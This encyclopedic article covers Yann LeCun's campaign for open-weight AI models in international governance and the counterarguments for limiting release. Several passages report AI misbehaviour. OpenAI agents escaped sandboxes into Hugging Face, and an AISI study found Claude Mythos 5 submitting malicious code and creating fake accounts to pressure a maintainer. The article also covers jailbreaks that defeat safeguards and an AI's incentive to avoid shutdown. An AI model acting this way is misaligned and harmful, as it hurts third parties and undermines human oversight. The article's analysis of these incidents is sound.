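# Yann LeCun's advocacy for open-weight AI models in international governance, 2023 to 2025

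## Background: LeCun, open-weight models and the disputes of 2023 to 2025

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind current AI. From 2023 to 2025, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he was among the most prominent scientific opponents of government limits on releasing AI models to the public. He argued his position to the US Senate, the UN Security Council and the French president. He objected most to rules that would stop developers from publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

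The dispute has continued since LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open weights. Three days later Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing. LeCun has not changed his position. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026), he compared banning open-source AI to trying to limit the printing press.

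### LeCun and the break with Hinton and Bengio

LeCun received his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a postdoctoral year at the University of Toronto and joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. There he worked on convolutional neural networks, which search for the same small patterns in every part of an image and later became the standard method of image recognition. He has been a professor at New York University since 2003. Facebook hired him in 2013 to build its AI research division, FAIR, which he ran until 2018, when he became chief AI scientist. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, gave this account of his career to the Senate Intelligence Committee and added that he advised Meta on AI strategy but did not develop its products or policies. But the release policy he defended was also Meta's, which Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, thought was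 "probably no coincidence".

LeCun had a scientific reputation independent of Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Journalists have called the three the "godfathers of AI" ever since, which is a large part of why their disagreement in 2023 drew so much attention.

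LeCun's split with Bengio and Hinton over AI risk opened up within a few months. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause on building larger AI systems. Hinton left Google, warning that more powerful systems were becoming more dangerous. TechSpot contrasted his departure with LeCun's view that the threat was "preposterously ridiculous". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list of signatories and that LeCun was missing from it.

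Two weeks later, at a Meta press event in Paris, LeCun gave his reasons. He said the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes their control was "just preposterous", because nobody would give a system such power without first testing it in a closed environment. He suggested that Hinton and Bengio suffered from a failure of imagination. He compared asking for AI safety rules in 2023 to asking people in 1930 to judge the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented and which careful engineering later made very reliable. Kahn also reported LeCun's forecast that developers would almost completely abandon large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, within a few years. That has not happened. On 22 June, LeCun faced Bengio in a public debate in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio and the physicist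 Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not.

By the autumn the dispute over extinction had turned into one over open models. In a post on X on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. He wrote that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. On this view, his old colleagues were sincere but were helping people he opposed.

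LeCun also had an audience in the French government. He was born near Paris, and the French state admitted him to the Legion of Honour in 2023. At the June press event he said he had personally advised President Emmanuel Macron on AI policy in the preceding days. That same week Mistral AI, a four-week-old Paris company, raised 105 million euros. Two of its three founders had been researchers at Meta, and it too would soon publish the weights of its models. A French company therefore also had a stake in the policy LeCun advocated.

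### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is in effect a very long formula. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the multipliers. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to make the correct next word in a sample of text more probable. The largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. Producing such a file takes a data centre full of specialised chips, but anyone with a decent internet connection can copy it.

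The developer of a *closed model* keeps the file. Users send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can see what people ask, refuse some requests, suspend accounts, correct the model or switch it off. Anyone can download the file of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machine, without the developer learning what they do with it. They can also study the model's inner workings, which outsiders cannot do through a chat window, and train it further.

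Of the things open weights allow, fine-tuning matters most in the policy debate. At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun said that AI systems are made in two phases. A developer first trains a *foundation model* on broad data, at great expense, and then someone fine-tunes it for a particular application. (The final EU law calls roughly the same thing a *general-purpose AI model*.) Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the initial training, so a university or a small company can do it. Researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA within weeks. But a user who holds the weights can also fine-tune a model to answer dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

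Officials have drawn different lessons from this. The US government's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA (2024), stressed the gains for small companies, researchers and non-profits that could not build such models themselves. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), a Democrat and a Republican, acknowledged those gains in a letter to Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA, and added that openness might keep a few firms from dominating the field, but they worried more about control. They argued that a developer can adapt a closed model once abuse is discovered, whereas a released model "will always be available to bad actors". As an example, they said that LLaMA wrote a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request ChatGPT declined.

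The example is weaker evidence than the senators wanted, because Meta had released the first LLaMA as a research model with little training in what to refuse. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of openness with the effect of missing safeguards. The senators also conceded that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed model. Their point about control does not depend on the example, though. If someone finds a new way to abuse an open-weight model, its developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

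*Open source* is a stricter term, though people in this debate often use it loosely. In software, it means that the human-readable source code is public and that anyone may use, study, modify and share it. The equivalent for AI is disputed, because weights are a product of training and do not reveal how the developer made them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition for software, issued one for AI in 2024. Its AI definition requires the weights, the code used in training, and enough information about the data for others to build a comparable system. Many open-weight models, including Meta's, do not meet this definition. LeCun and Meta still call them open source, so "open source" in his speeches usually means open weights.

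### The Llama releases

Before 2023 much of this was a question for specialists. Meta made it a practical one, at first by accident. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) and let approved researchers download it for non-commercial work. Someone posted the files to the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent take-down orders to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, but copies had already spread across the web and the company gave up, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2023) in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*. The episode was a clear test of whether a leaked model can be recalled, because one of the richest companies in the world tried within weeks and failed.

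In a letter dated 6 June, Blumenthal and Hawley said the leak was foreseeable and asked Meta what risk assessment it had done beforehand. On 18 July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, and this time deliberately published the weights, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It also argued that open release makes models safer because many outside developers can stress-test them and find faults sooner, and the faults then get fixed. LeCun would often repeat this argument. The release included a version tuned for conversation, which Meta's staff and outside testers had attacked to find weaknesses, and a policy that prohibited certain uses. Meta could not monitor whether people who ran the model on their own machines followed the policy.

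The licence had commercial limits too. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, a threshold that only a handful of Meta's largest rivals could reach. Another clause barred licensees from using Llama 2 to improve competing language models. Ordinary open-source licences contain neither restriction.

Llama 2 still trailed the best closed models, but Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, came close to them. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. Its page *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the largest version second of the 67 models it tracked at the time of release, level with a closed model OpenAI released in May and two points behind one Anthropic released in June. From then on, any rule about open weights would affect some of the most capable AI systems. A week after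 the release, NTIA advised the US government to watch for risks from open-weight models but not to restrict those then available.

LeCun told the Security Council that December that people had downloaded Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023 and had published 85,000 models derived from them. One developer may download many files many times, so the first figure does not show how many people used Llama. The second is better evidence that outsiders were building on Meta's work. Llama has since fallen far behind, and the 405B model has dropped to 169th of 248 in Epoch AI's ranking. Other developers' open models have stayed closer to the best closed models. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio and other experts, put the gap between the leading closed models and the best open-weight ones at less than a year.

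### Bletchley Park, the AI Act and Paris

Opponents contested LeCun's argument in three international settings. The first was the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, and where governments and companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same week (Mozilla, *A Third Way on AI*, 2023). Before the summit, LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He then signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla organised.

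The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few of them. It places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with a partial exemption for open models. The European Parliament passed its draft on 14 June 2023, the day after LeCun's remarks in Paris, and difficult negotiations with national governments took up the rest of that year.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The change of name from "safety" to "action" reflected a shift in emphasis towards investment and access. As part of the official run-up, Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting in San Francisco on AI openness and safety. Mozilla described the meeting in *A different take on AI safety* (2024).

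LeCun also campaigned against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. His wording grew firmer. He told the Senate in 2023 that there was a role for both proprietary and open models, and fifteen months later he told the Security Council that foundation models had to be open. The table lists his main interventions.

| Date | Occasion | What LeCun did |
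|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | Meta press event, Paris | Dismissed fears of losing control of AI and, as Kahn reported, attributed big companies' support for licensing to a wish to quash open-source competition |
| 22 June 2023 | Munk Debate, Toronto | Argued against Bengio and Tegmark that AI research poses no existential threat |
| 19 September 2023 | US Senate Intelligence Committee | Called for an open-source foundation for AI, but did not claim that every model "can or should be open sourced" |
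| 19 October 2023 | Interview with the Financial Times | Said that premature regulation would entrench the big technology companies |
| 29 October 2023 | Post on X | Accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture |
| Late October 2023 | Joint statement on safety and openness | Signed, alongside researchers, executives and a French minister |
| 19 December 2024 | UN Security Council, New York | Said that "foundation models must be free and open source" and asked governments not to hinder them |
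| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Argued again for open foundation models |

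## LeCun's case for releasing model weights

LeCun never wrote his case down as a single argument. He made it piecemeal to senators, journalists and his followers on X, and the emphasis shifted with the audience. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. The law should govern AI applications and products, and leave research and development alone.
2. When anyone can examine a model, more people find its faults and fix them, as happened with the software that runs the internet.
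3. AI assistants will stand between people and most of what they read, and a handful of suppliers cannot serve every language, culture and political view.
4. Current models reason and plan too poorly to threaten humanity, and engineers can build later ones to obey fixed objectives and guardrails.

LeCun concludes from these points that governments should not stop developers from publishing weights. This conclusion has a modest version and a sweeping one, which need different support. The modest version is that the world should have capable open-weight models and that governments should let developers publish models like Llama 2. The point about languages and cultures is nearly enough to support this version, as long as these models add little danger. Someone who fears a future system can accept the modest version and support legal restrictions on that system alone.

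The sweeping version of the case, under which no release would ever face a legal limit, also depends on the premise about danger, because better software and more varied assistants would not compensate anyone for a catastrophe. LeCun acknowledged this in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, saying that for people who believe the risks are existential "the trade-off is not a trade-off", though he considered that belief a big jump. He did not defend the sweeping version before the Senate, but he came close to doing so at the Security Council.

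### Regulating applications, not research

In posts on X in October 2023, LeCun wrote that rules on the deployment of products help to guarantee safety, but he objected to rules on research and development and to any that would make open-source AI illegal or difficult. This distinction makes sense given what an inspector can examine. The same foundation model can be used in a medical chatbot and a tool that drafts menus. An inspector can check whether the chatbot recommends wrong doses, but nobody can list every use of the model.

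LeCun particularly disliked rules that apply once a model exceeds a certain size or amount of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. He recalled an export control on computers faster than one gigaflop, or a billion calculations per second, a limit that Sony's PlayStation 2 exceeded when it came out in 2000. The example is a good warning against fixed thresholds, but it isn't an argument against testing a model directly for dangerous abilities.

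LeCun also thought the rules premature. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating leading-edge models was like regulating jet airliners in 1925. He had made a similar comparison, to turbojets, in Paris that June. He usually goes on to explain how flying became safe. He told TIME that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that engine makers have no separate department for turbojet safety, because a better engine is also a safer one, and that he expected the same of AI.

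The comparison partly holds, since a legislator in 1925 could not have written a useful rule about turbine blades, and much of the alarm in 2023 concerned systems that nobody knew how to design. But TIME's editors noted alongside LeCun's answer that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate in modern commercial aviation at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. It adds that the industry took decades to get there, whereas AI is changing faster than the institutions that would have to adapt to it.

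Aviation law also fits LeCun's rule badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new engine's design separately from the aircraft, and it can ground a type of aircraft after a crash. An engine is roughly aviation's closest equivalent to a foundation model, because it is a general component that other firms build into their products. The comparison therefore supports testing before release and recall afterwards, but no one can recall model weights after they are published.

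It is also unclear whether LeCun's line between research and deployment puts publishing weights on the research side. He treats it as part of open research, but posting a finished model's weights gives anyone who wants it a working system, which looks a lot like deployment. If a criminal then runs the model at home, regulators have no product to inspect and no vendor to fine. LeCun answers that societies already accept this kind of risk with general knowledge. In the Munk debate, he asked Tegmark, who teaches physics at MIT, why he was not worried that some of his students might be "baby Hitlers".

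LeCun was more accommodating in the Senate than on X. He did not state the rule to senators, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Such standards can apply to a model before anyone has built a product on it, so the position he presented as a Meta executive allowed rules that his slogan excludes.

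An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in the slogan. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to confine them to sandboxes, which are sealed test environments. A law that covered only finished products would not have required OpenAI to seal the sandboxes properly. LeCun calls such incidents preventable, and he may well be right, but a legal duty to prevent them would regulate research and development.

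### Many eyes and the early internet

The premise about finding faults comes from software. LeCun told the senators that academics and corporate laboratories wrote almost all software together in the 1950s and 1960s, and that companies such as IBM and General Motors set up user groups to share code. The internet and every cloud service still run on open-source programs such as the Linux operating system. He expected open models to improve in the same way, as Meta had argued when it released Llama 2. He also hoped that one open model would become an industry standard, as the internet had in 1992, so that dozens of companies would not each have to build their own.

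In the Financial Times interview, LeCun answered calls to control AI by comparing it to the early internet. People had made similar arguments when the internet was new, he said, and it flourished only because it stayed open and decentralised. He drew a commercial argument from the same history at a United Nations event in June 2026, in a speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). In the late 1990s, he said, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies like Sun Microsystems. A few years later, ordinary hardware running open-source software had wiped those systems out, and LeCun expects the same to happen to closed AI.

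This is a plausible forecast about cost and adoption, consistent with the thousands of models that outsiders built from Llama, but it is weaker as an argument about safety. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the code and replace the bad line, but model weights contain no such line. A tester can show that a certain prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions without knowing which of its billions of numbers are responsible. The usual repair is more training, which may change other behaviour as well.

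Outside scrutiny should help a good deal with accidental faults, such as invented legal citations or worse medical advice for some patients, because users and testers both want them fixed. It helps much less against deliberate abuse. Patches for server software spread because the people running the servers want them, but someone who uses a model to write malware wants the fault and will keep the old version.

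A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving outside researchers the weights under contract. LeCun could reply that a company will choose few testers, who will depend on its goodwill. He could also point to the leak of the first LLaMA.

The internet is also an awkward precedent for LeCun because he most wants open AI to spread power evenly, and the internet's open infrastructure did not do that. Open protocols and free server software made it cheap to start a website, yet a few companies, including Meta, his employer at the time, came to dominate search and social media.

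### Assistants, languages and the printing press

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else. He explained why most fully to TIME in January 2024. He predicted that people would stop using search engines and instead ask assistants that accompany them all day, so those assistants would become the repository of all human knowledge. He argued that no company on the American West Coast could have produced Wikipedia, which works because volunteers everywhere write it. Assistants, he said, will also need help from people around the world, who will contribute only to an open platform. He compared the need for diverse assistants to the need for a diverse press.

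LeCun said on the podcast that even a careful company could not build an unbiased assistant for everyone, partly for technical reasons and partly because people disagree about what counts as bias. A company that adjusts its model to satisfy one group will offend another. He was speaking shortly after people ridiculed Google's Gemini for generating pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform.

Only a few companies can afford to train a base model, so in LeCun's view variety among AI systems has to come from fine-tuning. He cited a founder of the Indian company Infosys who was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would work in all 22 of India's official languages. He also cited a former colleague who was working on models in Senegal's local languages so that people with little access to doctors could get medical information.

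A country that relies on a closed model can lose access through another government's decision, but it keeps any weights it has already downloaded. This is the strongest part of LeCun's case, because it requires no view about how dangerous AI might become. Later events have also supported it. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States was blocking foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had objected to LLaMA because no one could take it back, but for a foreign ministry or a hospital in Dakar, that is a reason to prefer it.

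LeCun also told the Senate that open release would help ensure that foundation models "are developed here and represent and share our values", meaning American values. This is hard to reconcile with his argument for diversity, which promised everyone else independence from those values. If thousands of assistants are built on one American base model, they all start from its developer's choice of training data, and fine-tuning on a small budget will change their language more easily than the rest of what they learned from that data. LeCun's later proposal for a shared international model is partly a response to this problem.

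Diversity requires several capable open models, and a law could allow for those while keeping the most powerful models closed. A model somewhat behind the best could still explain a prescription in Wolof. LeCun resists this compromise. In the speech that Belshaw transcribed, he said that people will eventually "just use the best system that's around", which would make open models useless if they always lagged behind. This seems too strong for everyday questions, where many users would hardly notice the difference, but it is more convincing for companies and governments, which would notice it.

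LeCun's favourite comparison for open-weight AI is the printing press. In the same speech he likened limits on access to AI to limits on printing in the fifteenth century and called them "medieval obscurantism". On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that printing led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, as well as to the Enlightenment and modern science, and he thinks nobody today would call the overall effect negative. He contrasted Europe with the Ottoman Empire, which he said banned printing in Arabic for two centuries, partly to protect a powerful guild of calligraphers. He similarly accuses the big AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they seek rules that protect their own business.

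LeCun's comparison to the printing press works for access to knowledge, and it is a fair reminder that incumbents like restrictions. But a press only reproduces what someone has written, while a current AI model can write the code for a cyberattack and, running as an agent, carry it out. LeCun also judges printing by its effects centuries later, when Europe had recovered from the wars. The history of printing cannot show whether the world would recover from an AI disaster, which is the question for people who fear an irreversible one.

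### Weak models now, guardrails later

The case for releasing every model depends on the premise about the danger of present and future models. LeCun told the Financial Times that present models did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason. He said no AI system could learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old does. He called debate about existential risk premature until someone had a design that could rival a cat at learning. He repeated the point a year later, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* (2024). When a departing OpenAI researcher called for work on controlling superhuman AI, LeCun asked for a hint of a design smarter than a house cat.

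His technical reason is that a language model produces text one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. In LeCun's view a person works differently, by imagining where a series of actions would lead and then choosing among them. He thinks text alone cannot teach a machine to do this, and he supported the point with some arithmetic in the interview with TIME:

- A large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
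- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerve carries roughly 20 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes.

The child has therefore taken in about 50 times as much data. The interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child has mostly seen the basic structure of a three-dimensional world. That is a good objection, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so bytes are a poor measure of learning. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never reaches text and that infants acquire it before they can speak. This may explain why household robots lag so far behind chatbots, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could plan an attack on a computer network, where almost every step consists of text.

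For future systems LeCun proposes a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. Its core is a *world model*, a component that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe the sequence as "state, action, next state". The system tries out series of actions in the world model and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. In simplified form:

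total cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking guardrails

If the penalties are high enough, the search rejects any plan predicted to break a guardrail. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that such a system could not, "by construction", produce an output that violated its guardrails, and that designing those guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

LeCun later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that planning fails if the objective does not express what its designers want or if the world model predicts badly. Either error would also defeat a guardrail, because the system checks only the outcomes it predicts, and it checks them against rules that people wrote. LeCun agreed that there would be unintended consequences and no mathematical proof of safety. He expected engineers to correct the guardrails as problems appeared, and he called it ridiculous to think that a slight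 mistake would kill everyone. His argument therefore assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from, which Hinton and Bengio doubt.

LeCun also argues that intelligent machines would have no wish to take over. He says evolution gave the urge to dominate to social species such as humans and baboons, but not to orangutans, which are clever and largely solitary. Hinton's worry does not require such an urge. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that an AI system may derive harmful subgoals from whatever goal people give it. For example, a machine that must finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

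Guardrails are also less effective on an open-weight model than on a closed one, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model, and whoever runs the planning software can delete a penalty from it. LeCun's answer is "my good AI against your bad AI", with the better-equipped majority acting as the police. Billy Perrigo, who interviewed him for TIME in 2024, pointed out that the police have a monopoly on force, which they would lack in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons too. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That comparison gives no reason to expect the defenders to win, even if it was true in 2024. LeCun also said in the interview that current systems do not make biological weapons easier to produce, but that future systems were "a different story".

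### The danger premise in 2026

In 2024 LeCun conceded on the podcast that critics who call language models uncontrollable are right. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* says he agrees with many safety researchers on this point but, unlike them, thinks the models are too weak to be a threat. By this reasoning, the models' safety depended on their weakness, at least until his alternative design arrived. The models have since become much stronger, and that design has not replaced them.

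LeCun's 2023 claim that models cannot reason or plan is no longer tenable. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Progress on planning has been just as fast. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

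LeCun has narrowed his claim. In the June 2026 speech he said that language models are smart only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He and Manyika also note that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". His prediction about pure language models may therefore still hold, but the risk is the same because a developer can publish the weights of a hybrid just as easily.

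Even the narrower claim is doubtful. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that diagnosed very hard simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. But Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task. LeCun is also still right that no robot can run a household. However, coding is not a harmless exception, because a system that is good only at coding can still break into computers.

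LeCun restated his position in an October 2026 interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Despite the title, he said "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face; he said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He blamed the incidents on poor oversight and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Eleven days later in Seoul, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is considerably more confident than his 2024 concession. He also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company AMI Labs is building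 world models for industry, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

The evidence supports LeCun's view of the sandboxes but not his view of the agents. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, which is the kind of carelessness LeCun has in mind. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often called such attacks harmful, yet it used them to pursue its assigned task, which is close to what Hinton fears.

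LeCun's diagnosis also gives little support to his case for open weights. If the sandbox keeps a capable agent safe, safety depends on whoever runs the model. Regulators can press OpenAI or Anthropic to fix a leaky sandbox, but once the weights are public, every user decides whether to use one, including users who want the agent to attack someone.

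## The case for limits on releasing the most capable models

Most people who want limits on open release think developers should be free to publish the weights of models like Llama 2, and they accept much of what LeCun says about research, competition and languages with few speakers. But they argue that developers should not publish the weights of models capable enough to help someone cause a disaster, at least until the world has learned to cope with what those models can do.

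Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to favour openness in its early years. He said that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a more qualified argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They wrote that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI, but that this might not hold for some models likely to appear in the near future.

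### A decision nobody can reverse

Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back, as Meta learned from the first LLaMA. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and models keep getting more capable. The argument for limits is that if some level of capability would let ordinary criminals cause mass casualties, publishing a model at that level would be a mistake nobody could correct, while a developer who wrongly holds a model back can still publish it later. The worry about irreversible release also came up in a roundtable at the Bletchley Park summit.

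Whether a model contributes to an extreme harm such as an epidemic depends on its few worst users, while whether Llama does more good than harm in schools depends on what most people do with it. Suppose one person in ten million wanted to kill on a large scale and could do so with a model's help. A model with 500 million users would then reach 50 such people. A closed model with as many users would reach them too, but its developer can watch for them and suspend their accounts.

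Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison overstates the danger of today's models, which people mostly use for harmless work. He and Bengio also fear that people will lose control of AI systems that pursue harmful subgoals. Open release makes that problem harder because a company can shut down a misbehaving agent on its own servers, but not copies running on other people's machines.

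The main weakness in Seger and colleagues' case is that they did not say exactly how capable a model must be before releasing it is dangerous. Lawmakers who need a measurable trigger have tended to use training compute, as the EU did in the AI Act. Seger and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 were arguably below the dangerous level, but advised developers to assume that the next generation might not be. Companies have since published several generations of open-weight models without any known catastrophe, so that advice was early at best.

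Seger and colleagues cited a related forecast that held up better, Anthropic's 2023 estimate that models might give serious help with biological misuse in two to three years. In 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections for its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar precaution that OpenAI took with ChatGPT Agent, also a closed model.

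Defenders of openness answer that closed models are not safe either, because someone can steal or leak the weights. Seger and colleagues themselves expected frequent leaks because the files are small. Safeguards on closed models also fail. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Keeping a model closed therefore gives only partial protection, but the developer can notice the ten attempts, block the user and repair the fault for everyone at once.

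Outside research is harder to weigh because it can support either side. Seger and colleagues described researchers who used open models, including Llama 2, to find prompts that also defeated the safeguards of GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues counted this as a danger of openness, but LeCun's supporters could count it as a benefit, since the researchers told closed developers about a fault they had missed. Seger and colleagues proposed staged release and deeper access for selected researchers as alternatives to full release. Staged release would reveal some problems while the developer could still halt the release, but it would do little for a hospital or ministry that wants a model nobody can withdraw.

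The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, accepts much of LeCun's case. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the report says that open weights can be critical for countries that cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. These countries can adapt a model to a minority language and keep sensitive data on their own devices. The report also says that no one can recall the weights after release. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on international policy, it also found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Bengio and LeCun therefore agree on many of the effects of open weights but disagree about how much danger would justify giving up the benefits.

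Some of those benefits do not require a very capable model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves using a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

### The marginal-risk test

A model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads may sound alarming, but it adds little risk if a library book explains the same thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a test around this point. They ask how much risk an open model adds to what already exists:

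marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk with only closed models, search engines and other existing tools

The group included researchers at Princeton and Stanford and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models. The test has six steps. The table follows one of the group's examples, in which hackers use a model to search software for security flaws.

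| Step | Searching for software flaws, as Kapoor and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or states use a model to automate the search for flaws |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Already considerable: free tools have long automated the search, and an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must close them all |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything |
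| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users doing this successfully with an open model; a closed developer would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Fairly easily: defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them; more capable models do not sharply favour attackers |

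Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had already caused clear harm by making such images easier to produce, since users could adapt the models to particular victims and run them on a laptop. The researchers saw no easy defence. The marginal-risk test therefore does not automatically favour openness.

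They also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. They added that this did not make those studies wrong. The November 2026 paper *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models.

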